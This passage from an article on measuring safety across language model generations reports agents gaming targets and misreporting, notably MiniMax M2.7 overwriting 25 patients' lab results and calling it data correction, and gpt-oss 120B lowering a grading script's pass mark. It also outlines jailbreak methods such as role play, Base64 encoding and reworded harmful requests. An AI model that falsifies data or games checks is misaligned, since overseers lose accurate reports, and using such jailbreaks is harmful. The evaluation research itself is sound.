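A more serious concern is that the team calibrated the tasks on Qwen3.5 4B, aiming for traps that this model fell into and twins that it could complete. Qwen3.5 27B probably shares much of its training with the 4B model, so this selection may have made the benchmark harder for the Qwen3.5 generation than for the next. Still, the benchmark also shows a large improvement between Claude models, which the team did not use for calibration. Claude Opus 4.8 caused no harm in 227 combinations where Opus 4.6 did, and caused harm in seven where Opus 4.6 did not, although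 the sizes of both models are undisclosed. Four of the nine authors work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but the team has released its code and tasks for others to check.

### Misconduct under pressure to meet a target

Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which now covers models from 2026, uses 40 scenarios to test agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 people, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the lab results of the other 25 and described this as correcting data errors.

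Each scenario has two versions, one that requires the result and one that only presents it as desirable. Up to four language models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as misconduct.

Li and colleagues compared models from nine product families with their predecessors. The misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four, but most of these comparisons are not between models of the same size. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for neighbouring releases in three of the families: three Kimi K2 models at about one trillion parameters each; MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5 at 230 billion; and GLM 4.5 and 4.7 at 355 billion, with GLM 5.2 at 744 billion. The table entries marked "probably" are inferred from the sizes of these neighbouring releases.

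| Older and newer model | Total size | Misconduct (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.6 27B | similar | 39.2 → 43.8 | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 0905, K2.6 | probably equal | 32.5 → 33.8 | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| MiniMax M2, M2.7 | probably equal | 42.5 → 35.9 | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| GLM 4.6, 5.1 | probably doubled | 30.4 → 25.0 | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
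| Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | undisclosed | 35.4 → 28.8 | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Grok 4.1, 4.20 | undisclosed | 40.0 → 62.8 | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 6.3 → 21.2 | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7 | undisclosed | 1.3 → 0.0 | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 55.6 → 43.8 | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the sizes of those models are unknown. None of the three pairs of similar size shows a clear change in the rate of misconduct. MiniMax's average severity score did fall from 1.68 to 1.37, which is more than chance would explain.

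The smaller Qwen pair matches only in total parameters. Qwen3 has no dense 30B model, so the older model is presumably the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3.6 27B is dense and uses about eight times as many parameters per token.

The interval for this pair rules out a fall of more than about 12 points, so Qwen3.6 improved on Qwen3 by much less, if at all, than Qwen3.8 improved on Qwen3.5 in the coding tasks. The two results could both be true if Alibaba made its agents safer only after Qwen3.6, or if the newer training improved resistance to traps more than honesty about missed targets. Li and colleagues did not test Qwen3.8. Like Feng and colleagues, they say that their benchmark cannot support causal claims about training.

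One also cannot correct for an unknown change in size, because size does not affect misconduct in a consistent direction. In 13 of 80 runs, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview behaved safely and Qwen3.6 27B did not, while the reverse happened once. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family, the 120B model misbehaved in ten runs where the 20B model was safe, and the reverse happened in four. In one of those ten, the larger model read the source code of a grading script and found that it could lower the pass mark.

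Many of these failures occur even though the model can recognise that the behaviour is wrong or risky. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.6 27B to judge its own runs, it rated 25 of its 35 cases of misconduct as unethical. Feng and colleagues similarly found agents that recognised a risk, considered stopping and then went ahead. A test that only checks whether a model recognises or refuses a harmful request would miss these failures.

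*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a third agent benchmark, tested 12 models in 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved unsafely less often than DeepSeek V3.2, but it has 1.6 trillion parameters and V3.2 has 671 billion, so its larger size may explain some of the improvement.

### Security flaws in generated code

A model can also do harm by mistake, by writing a program that works but that attackers can exploit. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested this in 32 models from seven families, covering three successive stages of each family. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks in five programming languages. The prompts did not mention security. One set of tests checked whether a program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

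The main measure is the gap between working code and code that is both working and secure:

$$\Delta(k) = \mathrm{func}@k - \mathrm{func\text{-}sec}@k$$

Here func@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts works, averaged over the tasks, and func-sec@$k$ is the probability that at least one attempt is both working and secure. If $c$ of the 100 programs for a task pass, the probability for that task is

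$$1 - \binom{100-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{100}{k}$$

A task with two secure programs therefore scores 0.02 for one attempt and about 0.75 for fifty. The gap at one attempt reflects how often a model writes code that works but is insecure, while the gap at fifty reflects how often it fails to find any secure solution.

The share of code that both worked and was secure at one attempt rose in every family from the first stage to the last. But at fifty attempts, the gap for the largest Qwen, GLM and Kimi models was wider at the middle stage than at the first, by 7.4, 4.2 and 3.6 percentage points. By the last stage, GLM's gap was clearly narrower than at the start, and Qwen's and Kimi's no longer differed significantly from their starting gaps. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss this setback. The evidence for it is moderate, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.028, and chance alone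 would make one or two of the 28 such comparisons between stages appear significant.

Size changed along the way in two of these three families. The large Qwen models went from 235 to 480 and then 397 billion parameters, and GLM doubled in size at its last stage, so its recovery is not a same-size result. Only Kimi stayed at about one trillion throughout, and its last model was specialised for code. Four first steps did keep the total size constant:

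| First step | Total size | Change in gap, one attempt (points) | Change in gap, fifty attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → V3.2 | 671B | −1.1 | −11.4 |
| GLM 4.5 → 4.7 | 355B | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Kimi K2 → K2.5 | 1T | +0.5 | +3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.1 → M2.5 | 230B | +1.0 | −0.2 |

With one attempt per task, none of the changes is statistically significant. With fifty attempts, all but MiniMax's are significant, and they go in both directions. A newer model of the same size may therefore write more or less secure code than its predecessor, and the difference may not show up in a test that takes one program per task.

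The smaller Qwen models, which had 30, 30 and 27 billion parameters at the three stages, had no such setback. Santos de Moura and colleagues report how much the small and large models' gaps differed at each stage. Combined with the large models' changes, these differences imply that the small models' gap at fifty attempts narrowed by about 3 points at the first step and 10 at the second. The team did not test either change for significance.

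### Attacks on chat models

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a chat model's safety training. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe.

| Model | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
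| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 7B (first generation) | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, answering directly | 1.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 2.7 | 48.0 |

In the Qwen series, robustness to attack changed far more than refusal of plain requests. From the first generation to Qwen2.5, the rate of unsafe responses rose by 5 points on plain requests and by 44 points under attack. Qwen3 8B recovered most of the lost robustness when it answered directly but less than half when it reasoned first. On plain requests, the two modes differed by under 2 points. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Qwen2.5 7B gave the fewest unsafe answers of the three 7B Qwen models on OR-Bench, so its results on plain requests did not reveal its weakness under attack.

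The published comparisons for Llama are less precise. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with the same six attacks and reported success rates below 30% for both. This suggests Llama 3.1 retained some robustness, but one model could still be several times as vulnerable as the other.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), since extended to models as recent as Qwen3, reaches a more negative conclusion about Llama 3. The study tested how well models resist jailbreaks, classify text despite misleading changes of wording, and choose a correct answer over a plausible false one. The Llama 3 models did much worse overall on all three. In many cases, newer Qwen models were also no more robust than older ones. The Llama comparison includes base models, which have had no safety training, so its overall result only partly reflects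 the chat models.

The decline in robustness that Liu and colleagues report for Llama 3 and the rise in compliance with plain harmful requests on SORRY-Bench are both changes toward less safe behavior, but the available figures don't show which was larger. Robustness also depends on the attack. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten attack strategies on 13 models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, and found that every model was vulnerable to some of them.

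Comparisons between generations are also harder to interpret when a language model writes the attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Newer models of the same size are usually more capable, so a test that keeps the same attacker can make them look more robust even if their safety training is no better. This cannot explain Llama 3's poor result, since its greater capability should have helped it against the model-written attacks that Liu and colleagues used. But it could account for some of the improvements measured this way in other families, unless the researchers also use an attacker at least as capable as the newest target.

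## How much of a reported difference comes from the test?

The attacker is one of several test settings that can make a new model look safer or less safe than it is. Researchers also decide what text surrounds each prompt, how the model samples its answer and who labels the result. These choices can double a refusal rate or reverse the safety ranking of two generations, even though the models' parameters stay the same.

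### System prompts, chat templates and reasoning

A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's first message. Llama 2 originally came with one that emphasised safety. Röttger and colleagues ran the 70B chat model with and without it on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. They labelled the responses by hand, using "partial refusal" for those that mixed refusing with answering.

| Llama 2 70B | Full refusals (%) | Partial refusals (%) | Total (%) |
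|---|---|---|---|
| With the original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 59.6 |
| Without it | 14.0 | 15.6 | 29.6 |

Removing Llama 2's original system prompt halved its false refusals on XSTest, and the model still didn't fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe prompts. Meta dropped the system prompt after criticism that included an early version of the XSTest paper. If a team tests Llama 2 with its original prompt and Llama 3 with none, 30 points of the difference in false refusals could come from the prompt.

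Xie and colleagues tested the Llama models without a system prompt for their main SORRY-Bench results, then added one that asked for both safety and helpfulness. With the prompt, compliance with unsafe instructions fell from 14% to 2% for Llama 2 7B and from 22% to 9% for Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 is still more cautious when both models get the prompt, but Llama 3 with the prompt looks safer than Llama 2 without it.

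Leaving out the chat template can have an even larger effect. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers at the start and end of each turn, and the template puts the same markers around a user's prompt. Xie and colleagues deliberately omitted these markers.

| Model | Compliance with markers (%) | Compliance without markers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 22 |
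| Llama 2 70B | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 33 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 26 |

Without the chat template markers, Llama 2 7B complies twice as often as Llama 3 8B, and the gap between the 70B models shrinks from 23 points to 5. A researcher who forgot the template would conclude that the small model had become much safer between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 2 probably learned to refuse mainly in the format of its training conversations, and Llama 3's refusals depend less on the format.

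Newer models have a further setting, which is whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. A difference appeared at 90%. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan altered these models on purpose, so the experiment does not show that released models have such hidden problems, but it is a good reason to test with reasoning both on and off, as Kaplan recommends.

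### Who labels the responses

Röttger and colleagues compared their own labels with two automated methods. One searched for typical refusal phrases, and the other asked GPT-4 to classify each response. The table shows the percentage of Llama 2 70B's responses that each method counted as full or partial refusals.

| Prompts | System prompt | Human labels | Phrase search | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
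| Harmless | yes | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| Harmless | no | 29.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| Unsafe | yes | 100.0 | 98.0 | 85.0 |
| Unsafe | no | 100.0 | 95.5 | 73.0 |

All three methods show that removing the system prompt reduces false refusals, but their estimates of the reduction range from 20 to 30 points. The last row is more worrying because GPT-4 classified 27% of the responses as full compliance with an unsafe request, while the human annotators found no such case. A study that relied on GPT-4's labels would have reported a serious safety problem that did not exist.

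Phrase search did well here but poorly on SORRY-Bench, where Xie and colleagues measured how well various judges agreed with people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for phrase search, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for their own fine-tuned 7B judge. Style can mislead even the fine-tuned judge. It mistook a long bulleted list of healthy eating advice for help with promoting anorexia, and it counted a tweet denying climate change as a refusal because a disclaimer followed.

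Style changes between generations, as when Meta cut down on apologies in its training data, so a judge may make more mistakes on one model than on the next. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this creates false differences. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

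$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, $t$ and $f$ are 0.76 and 0.16 for one model and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and they recommend reporting its errors separately for each model.

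As the two judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit showed, the risk is greater for harmful compliance than for false refusals.

### Temperature and repeated attempts

A model can refuse a request on one run and comply with it on the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, running each prompt at four temperatures with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 runs.

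Overall rates are much more stable, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Xie and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 for six models, including the two Llama 3 models, and no compliance rate moved by more than five points. Random sampling could still easily account for a two-point difference between generations.

Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers, but Larsen found that 5 to 12% of prompts still changed label across seeds at this setting, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also contributed. Qwen2.5 7B gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 prompts, but the judge labelled that text inconsistently for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one of 643 such prompts, so the judge's inconsistency also varied with the model being tested.

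Temperature 0 can also bias the result. Suppose a model would comply with a request in 40% of attempts and refuse in the rest, and its first token determines which. At temperature 0 it always picks the more likely token, so it never complies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends keeping the temperature of interest and averaging several answers to each prompt.

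When a model answers each prompt several times, a study can average the results or count a success if any answer is harmful. Under the second rule, the success rate rises with the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts on which an earlier study had reported 31% success against Llama 2 7B with one attempt each. With 50 attempts per prompt at a temperature of 2.0, they measured 83% without using any jailbreak. The two studies used different judges, but the number of attempts probably accounts for most of the increase. A fair comparison of two generations therefore requires the same number of attempts for each and the same rule for combining the results.

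Across all 20 of Larsen's runs, Qwen2.5 7B refused an average of 81.3% of the harmful prompts, and the newer Qwen3 8B refused 92.5%. An 11-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but Larsen's table of settings doesn't list Qwen3's reasoning mode. The table does list a 512-token limit, which could cut off a reasoning model before it reaches its answer.

### Tests that newer models may have seen

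If a test is public before a model's training ends, it can get into the training data, which is called contamination. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some recent base models reproduce complete questions and reference answers from some of 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for these items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, an older model.

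In safety tests, contamination usually makes the newer generation look better. XSTest came out after Llama 2, so only later models could have trained on it. If a developer includes the prompts or close imitations in post-training, the model learns to give the desired response to them without necessarily improving elsewhere. Contamination is unlikely to explain why Llama 3 complied with more harmful requests than Llama 2, because it should have made Llama 3 comply with fewer. It could explain part of the fall in false refusals, or part of the improvement in the Qwen models.

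Writing new prompts is one way to check whether a difference comes from the test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updated a safety benchmark from 2024 and ran 14 models on both versions with the same judge. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), the models scored on average 0.06 lower on the new English prompts. Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher, so there is no sign that it had memorised the old ones. The drop for most other models could be due to contamination or harder prompts.

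The drop was much larger for Qwen3Guard-8B, which classifies text as safe or unsafe and is not a chat model. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), its accuracy was 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on new ones. Contamination is again only one possible cause.

A model can also adapt to the style of a test without having seen its prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reworded requests from AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, to remove alarming words while keeping the harmful intent. Attack success rose sharply in all ten models tested. A new generation could therefore score better on these benchmarks by reacting more strongly to alarming words, while barely improving against a user who phrases the same request calmly.

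### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) has several of these problems. Mitra attacked one chat model from each of four Gemma generations, using an evolutionary algorithm that started from 400 HarmBench requests. The algorithm varied the attack strategy (such as role play), the encoding (such as Base64) and the type of harm, and kept the best attack for each combination, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Mitra ran the search with three random seeds per model.

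| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7B | 9B | 12B | 31B |
| Responses that were not refusals (%) | 59.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 33.9 |
| Harmful responses (%) | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Range of harmful responses over seeds (%) | – | 9.7–30.6 | 32.9–35.2 | 7.5–14.8 |
| Harmful responses to unmodified requests (%) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

The first version of the paper counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack. The second version, from November 2026, also requires the response to contain harmful content, which lowers the rates by a factor of two to three. The change has the largest effect on individual categories. For copyright requests, the first version reported 100% success for all four generations, while the second reports between 16% and 34%. Under both definitions, Gemma 3 is the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4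 the least.

The first version also reported p-values of about 0.03 for the main differences, but Mitra has since withdrawn them because they resulted from a programming error. In a permutation test, the p-value is the share of all possible divisions of the six results into two groups of three that separate them at least as strongly as the real division. There are 20 possible divisions, and even if every Gemma 3 result is higher than every Gemma 2 result, swapping the two groups gives an equally extreme division. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. With four seeds per model, the minimum would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

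The 400 unmodified requests provide stronger statistical evidence. If they are independent, the increase from 5.2% to 11.3% between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. This makes it less likely that Gemma 3's poor result came only from three lucky runs of the algorithm, though it does not establish how the two models compare under attack.

The judge's labels are less certain. Mitra used Llama 3.1 70B to check 52 responses, 46 of which the 8B judge had labeled harmful. The two models' refusal labels matched 96% of the time, but the larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful labels (74%). Kappa for harm was 0.15, but kappa tends to be low when nearly all items in a sample have the same label, as they do here, so the confirmation rate is more informative.

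False alarms by the 8B judge probably don't explain the improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The larger judge confirmed 18 of the 8B judge's 21 harmful labels for cybercrime, 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright. Most successful attacks on Gemma 3 involved cybercrime or misinformation, while those on Gemma 4 involved misinformation or copyright. If the confirmation rates apply to all generations, correcting for false alarms would lower Gemma 4's attack success rate by a larger proportion than Gemma 3's, making the improvement larger. But these samples are very small, and the correction doesn't account for harmful responses that the 8B judge missed.

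Mitra also tested the attacks found for each generation on the other three. Between 4.5% and 6.7% of the attacks from other generations drew harmful responses from Gemma 3. The attacks developed against Gemma 2 had succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 itself, so reusing them would make Gemma 3 look safer. New attacks developed for each model give the opposite result. A fixed set of jailbreaks favours models that were not used to develop it.

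Finally, the models differ in size as well as generation. Gemma 4 is more than four times as large as Gemma 1, and Gemma 3 also introduced image input. Researchers could retest the rise in attack success from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 at a constant size by comparing their 27B models.

### How precise is a difference of 23 points?

On SORRY-Bench, Llama 2 70B complied with 12% of 440 unsafe instructions and Llama 3 70B with 35%. If the prompts are independent and one treats the two sets of results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

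$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{440} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{440}} \approx 0.0275$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 18 to 28 points.

But both models answered the same prompts, and some prompts are more likely than others to get a harmful answer from any model. Miller's formula for paired results takes this into account:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

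Here $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the two models' standard errors, and $r$ is the correlation between their results on individual prompts. If Llama 3 followed every instruction that Llama 2 followed, $r$ would be about 0.5 and the interval would narrow to 19 to 27 points. Readers can't work out the actual overlap from the overall rates, so researchers should publish the result for each prompt.

Clustering can have the opposite effect. A change of policy on legal advice, for example, could affect all ten SORRY-Bench prompts in that category at once. They then provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. With $m$ prompts per category and a correlation $\rho$ between the differences within a category, the standard error grows by a factor of about

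$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 1.9, and the original interval widens to about 13 to 33 points. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage.

Whether to cluster by category depends on the claim. If the claim is about harmful requests in general, the 44 categories are a sample of possible topics, and the wider interval from clustering is appropriate. Clustering is unnecessary if the claim is only about these 44, because the interval doesn't need to account for other categories that could have been picked. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and clustered errors to three or more models, as a comparison of Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 requires.

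These intervals estimate how much the difference might vary with another selection of prompts if the rest of the test stayed the same. Without the chat markers, Llama 2 7B complied with 44% of the instructions and Llama 3 8B with 22%. The same calculation gives an interval of 16 to 28 points for this difference, with the older model doing worse, which is about as precise as the result for the 70B models. A narrow interval can't show that a template is missing, or whether more tokens, new data or a new preference method caused the difference.

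### What to fix and report

The same test setting can require different input for each model. For example, each model needs its own chat template because the markers differ between generations. With system prompts, it is reasonable either to compare the models by using no prompt or the same one for both, or to compare the products as released by using each developer's default.

| Setting | For a fair comparison | What to report |
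|---|---|---|
| Model | same numerical precision | exact release, size and any compression |
| Template | each model's own | the full text sent to the model |
| System prompt | same for both, or both defaults | its exact wording |
| Reasoning | same mode, or both modes where available | mode and token limit |
| Sampling | same temperature and number of attempts | seeds and the rule for combining attempts |
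| Response length | enough room for a complete answer | limit and share of responses cut off |
| Prompts | same set, including some unpublished ones | date, source and results for each prompt |
| Attacks | same effort against each model | which model the attacks were developed on |
| Judge | same judge and definition of harm | errors against human labels for each model |

The table includes compression because many people run open models with their parameters rounded to save memory. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists this rounding, called quantization, among the details that significantly affect attack success, along with tokenization and chat templates.

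Kaplan adds an easy check, running the complete test twice on the same model. The difference between the two scores should be close to zero. If two runs of Llama 3 8B differ by three points, the test can't establish a three-point difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

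## Can release comparisons separate tokens, data and preference methods?

Comparing two releases cannot separate the effects of token count, data and preference methods, because it measures only the total change in behaviour. Adding more generations, a second size or dozens of other models introduces new unknowns or requires an assumption that is hard to defend for refusal. Release comparisons can still rule out some simple explanations, such as that false refusals fall only because developers train on more text.

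### More unknowns than equations

The notation used so far treats post-training, $P$, as a single item. A question about preference methods requires splitting it into the post-training data, the preference method and the refusal policy, meaning the developer's rules about which requests a model should decline. If the effects simply add up, the change between two generations at one size is

$$\Delta Y = \delta_D + \delta_Q + \delta_S + \delta_M + \delta_R$$

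Here $\delta_D$ is the effect of the extra pretraining tokens, $\delta_Q$ of the new pretraining data, $\delta_S$ of the new post-training data, $\delta_M$ of the preference method, and $\delta_R$ of the refusal policy.

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta changed all five, which gives one equation with five unknowns. For Llama 3.1 it kept the stated token count near 15 trillion, so $\delta_D$ is roughly zero and four unknowns remain. The two steps together give two equations with nine unknowns, because Meta made different changes each time and the unknowns don't carry over. For example, it added DPO to PPO in the first step and dropped PPO in the second. Qwen's two steps from 1.5 to 2.5 have ten unknowns, since the token count rose both times.

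Running more benchmarks on the same models doesn't help separate the effects of tokens, data and preference methods, because each effect can differ between benchmarks. Extra pretraining, for example, might reduce false refusals by ten points on XSTest and by two on OR-Bench. Each added benchmark therefore gives another equation but also a new set of unknown effects.

A researcher could save some unknowns by assuming that each doubling of the tokens has the same effect, $b$, in every family. For step $i$ this gives

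$$\Delta Y_i = b \,\log_2\!\frac{D_{i,\text{new}}}{D_{i,\text{old}}} + u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the combined effect of everything else. The two Llama steps and the two Qwen steps are then four equations with five unknowns, namely $b$ and four values of $u$. Each further pair of releases adds one equation and one more $u$, so there is always one unknown too many. The usual way out is to assume that the other effects are unrelated to the growth in tokens. That is doubtful here, because developers tend to enlarge the dataset and overhaul the post-training in the same release.

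The token counts are uncertain. Yang and colleagues report 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 as a whole, while Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, list 4 trillion for the 7B model. Qwen2's 7 trillion is 1.2 doublings above the first figure and 0.8 above the second.

The effects of separate changes may also not add up. With five parts of the recipe, each either old or new, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible models, and Meta released two of them. Lin and colleagues' experiment, which swapped post-training changes between Llama 3 and 3.1, covers a small share of these combinations but shows an interaction. On MATH, moving to the new base model adds 1.1 points with the old post-training and 5.6 points with the new. The total gain between the official chat models is 21.5 points, so the base model accounts for 5% of the gain if it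 is changed first and 26% if the post-training is changed first.

Pretraining data and preference method also interact in their effect on refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) started from a checkpoint of Pythia 1B, a small open model, about 50 billion tokens into pretraining. It trained one copy on 500 million more tokens of web text and another on 500 million tokens of safety-related text, then gave both the same SFT and DPO. DPO made both copies refuse fewer harmful prompts, but the copy with the safety text lost far less of its refusal on every benchmark, even though it had refused slightly less than the other after SFT. The effect of the same DPO therefore depended on the last 1% of the pretraining data. A 1B model with so little pretraining can't show how large this interaction is in Llama or Qwen, but the result is a reason not to expect $\delta_M$ to have one fixed value.

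### How much of the fall came without more tokens?

The token count barely changed between Llama 3 and 3.1, so comparing them might at least measure the part of an improvement that needed no extra tokens. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models to rate offensive texts while playing a persona. The small Llama models refused 76.5%, 23.5% and 6.1% of the prompts in three successive generations, ending with Llama 3.1. The step from Llama 3 to 3.1 accounts for 17.3 of the 70.4 percentage points, or 25%, of the total fall in the refusal rate.

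That share depends on the scale. A common alternative to percentage points is the log-odds of the refusal rate $p$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The three rates become 1.18, −1.18 and −2.73. On this scale, the rate falls by 2.37 in the first step and by 1.55 in the second, about 40% of the total. In terms of ratios, the refusal rate fell by a factor of 3.3 in the first step and 3.8 in the second, so by that measure more than half of the improvement came without more tokens. The table shows the second step's share on four scales, including the standard deviations used in signal detection theory, for the offensiveness task and the politeness task from the same study.

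| Scale | Offensiveness (%) | Politeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 5 |
| Standard deviations | 36 | 33 |
| Log-odds | 40 | 41 |
| Ratios (logarithm of the rate) | 53 | 44 |

The two scales give different results because the same change in log-odds moves a rate by more percentage points when it starts near 50% than when it starts near 0 or 100%. If Meta had made the changes from Llama 3 to 3.1 first, and they had shifted Llama 2 by the same 1.55 log-odds, the refusal rate would have dropped from 76.5% to 41.0%, which is 36 points instead of 17. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many users a model turns away. Log-odds are usually better for comparing the strength of two changes in training, although nobody has shown that training effects on refusal add up on that scale. Researchers should at least choose a scale before seeing the results.

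The wording of the task makes an even bigger difference. Some prompts let the model answer freely, some demanded only a label, and some also told it to pick one of the options. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that with free answers, Llama 2 7B refused 60.9% of prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 54.6%, a drop of 6 points compared with 53 across all formats. If free answers made up a third of the prompts, as the balanced design implies, Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 18% of them, since its overall rate was 6.1%. The step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 then accounts for 85 to 90% of the fall in free-answer refusals. By the same arithmetic, Llama 2 7B refused about 84% of prompts in the two stricter formats and Llama 3 8B about 8%, so the step to Llama 3.1 accounts for at most 9% of the fall there. Part of this contrast may come from the study's phrase search, which could miss refusals that come later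 in a free answer.

The second step's share of the total change varies further on other benchmarks. Measured in percentage points, it is 7% on XSTest in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas. On OR-Bench it is 111%, because false refusals rose slightly from Llama 2 to Llama 3 before falling.

Whichever figure one uses, the remainder does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens, because Meta also changed everything else in the first step. Nor does it set an upper limit on that effect. For example, if the new pretraining data had made Llama 3 more cautious, the extra tokens could have caused a larger fall than the one observed, with the data offsetting part of it.

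These numbers rule out tokens as the only explanation. False refusals fell substantially between Llama 3 and 3.1 without a notable increase in tokens. On the offensiveness task, successive 7B Qwen models refused 0.39%, 2.07% and 0.19% of the prompts as their pretraining grew from 3 to 7 to 18 trillion tokens. If only token count mattered and more tokens always pushed refusals in one direction, the rate could not have risen and then fallen.

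### What a second size adds

With two sizes from each generation, a researcher can compare the changes themselves. On the offensiveness task, false refusals fell by 0.20 points between Qwen1.5 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.39% to 0.19%, and by 17.27 points between the 32B models, from 17.27% to zero. The difference in differences is

$$(0 - 17.27) - (0.19 - 0.39) = -17.07 \text{ points}$$

Economists use this calculation to estimate the effect of a policy that applies to one group and not to another. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the second group's change shows what would have happened to the first without the policy, and subtracting it leaves the policy's effect. Among the Qwen models there is no such untouched group, because both sizes moved to the new recipe. The subtraction removes whatever affected the two sizes equally, which may include most of the effect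 of the extra tokens. What remains is the sum of five differences, one for each part of the recipe:

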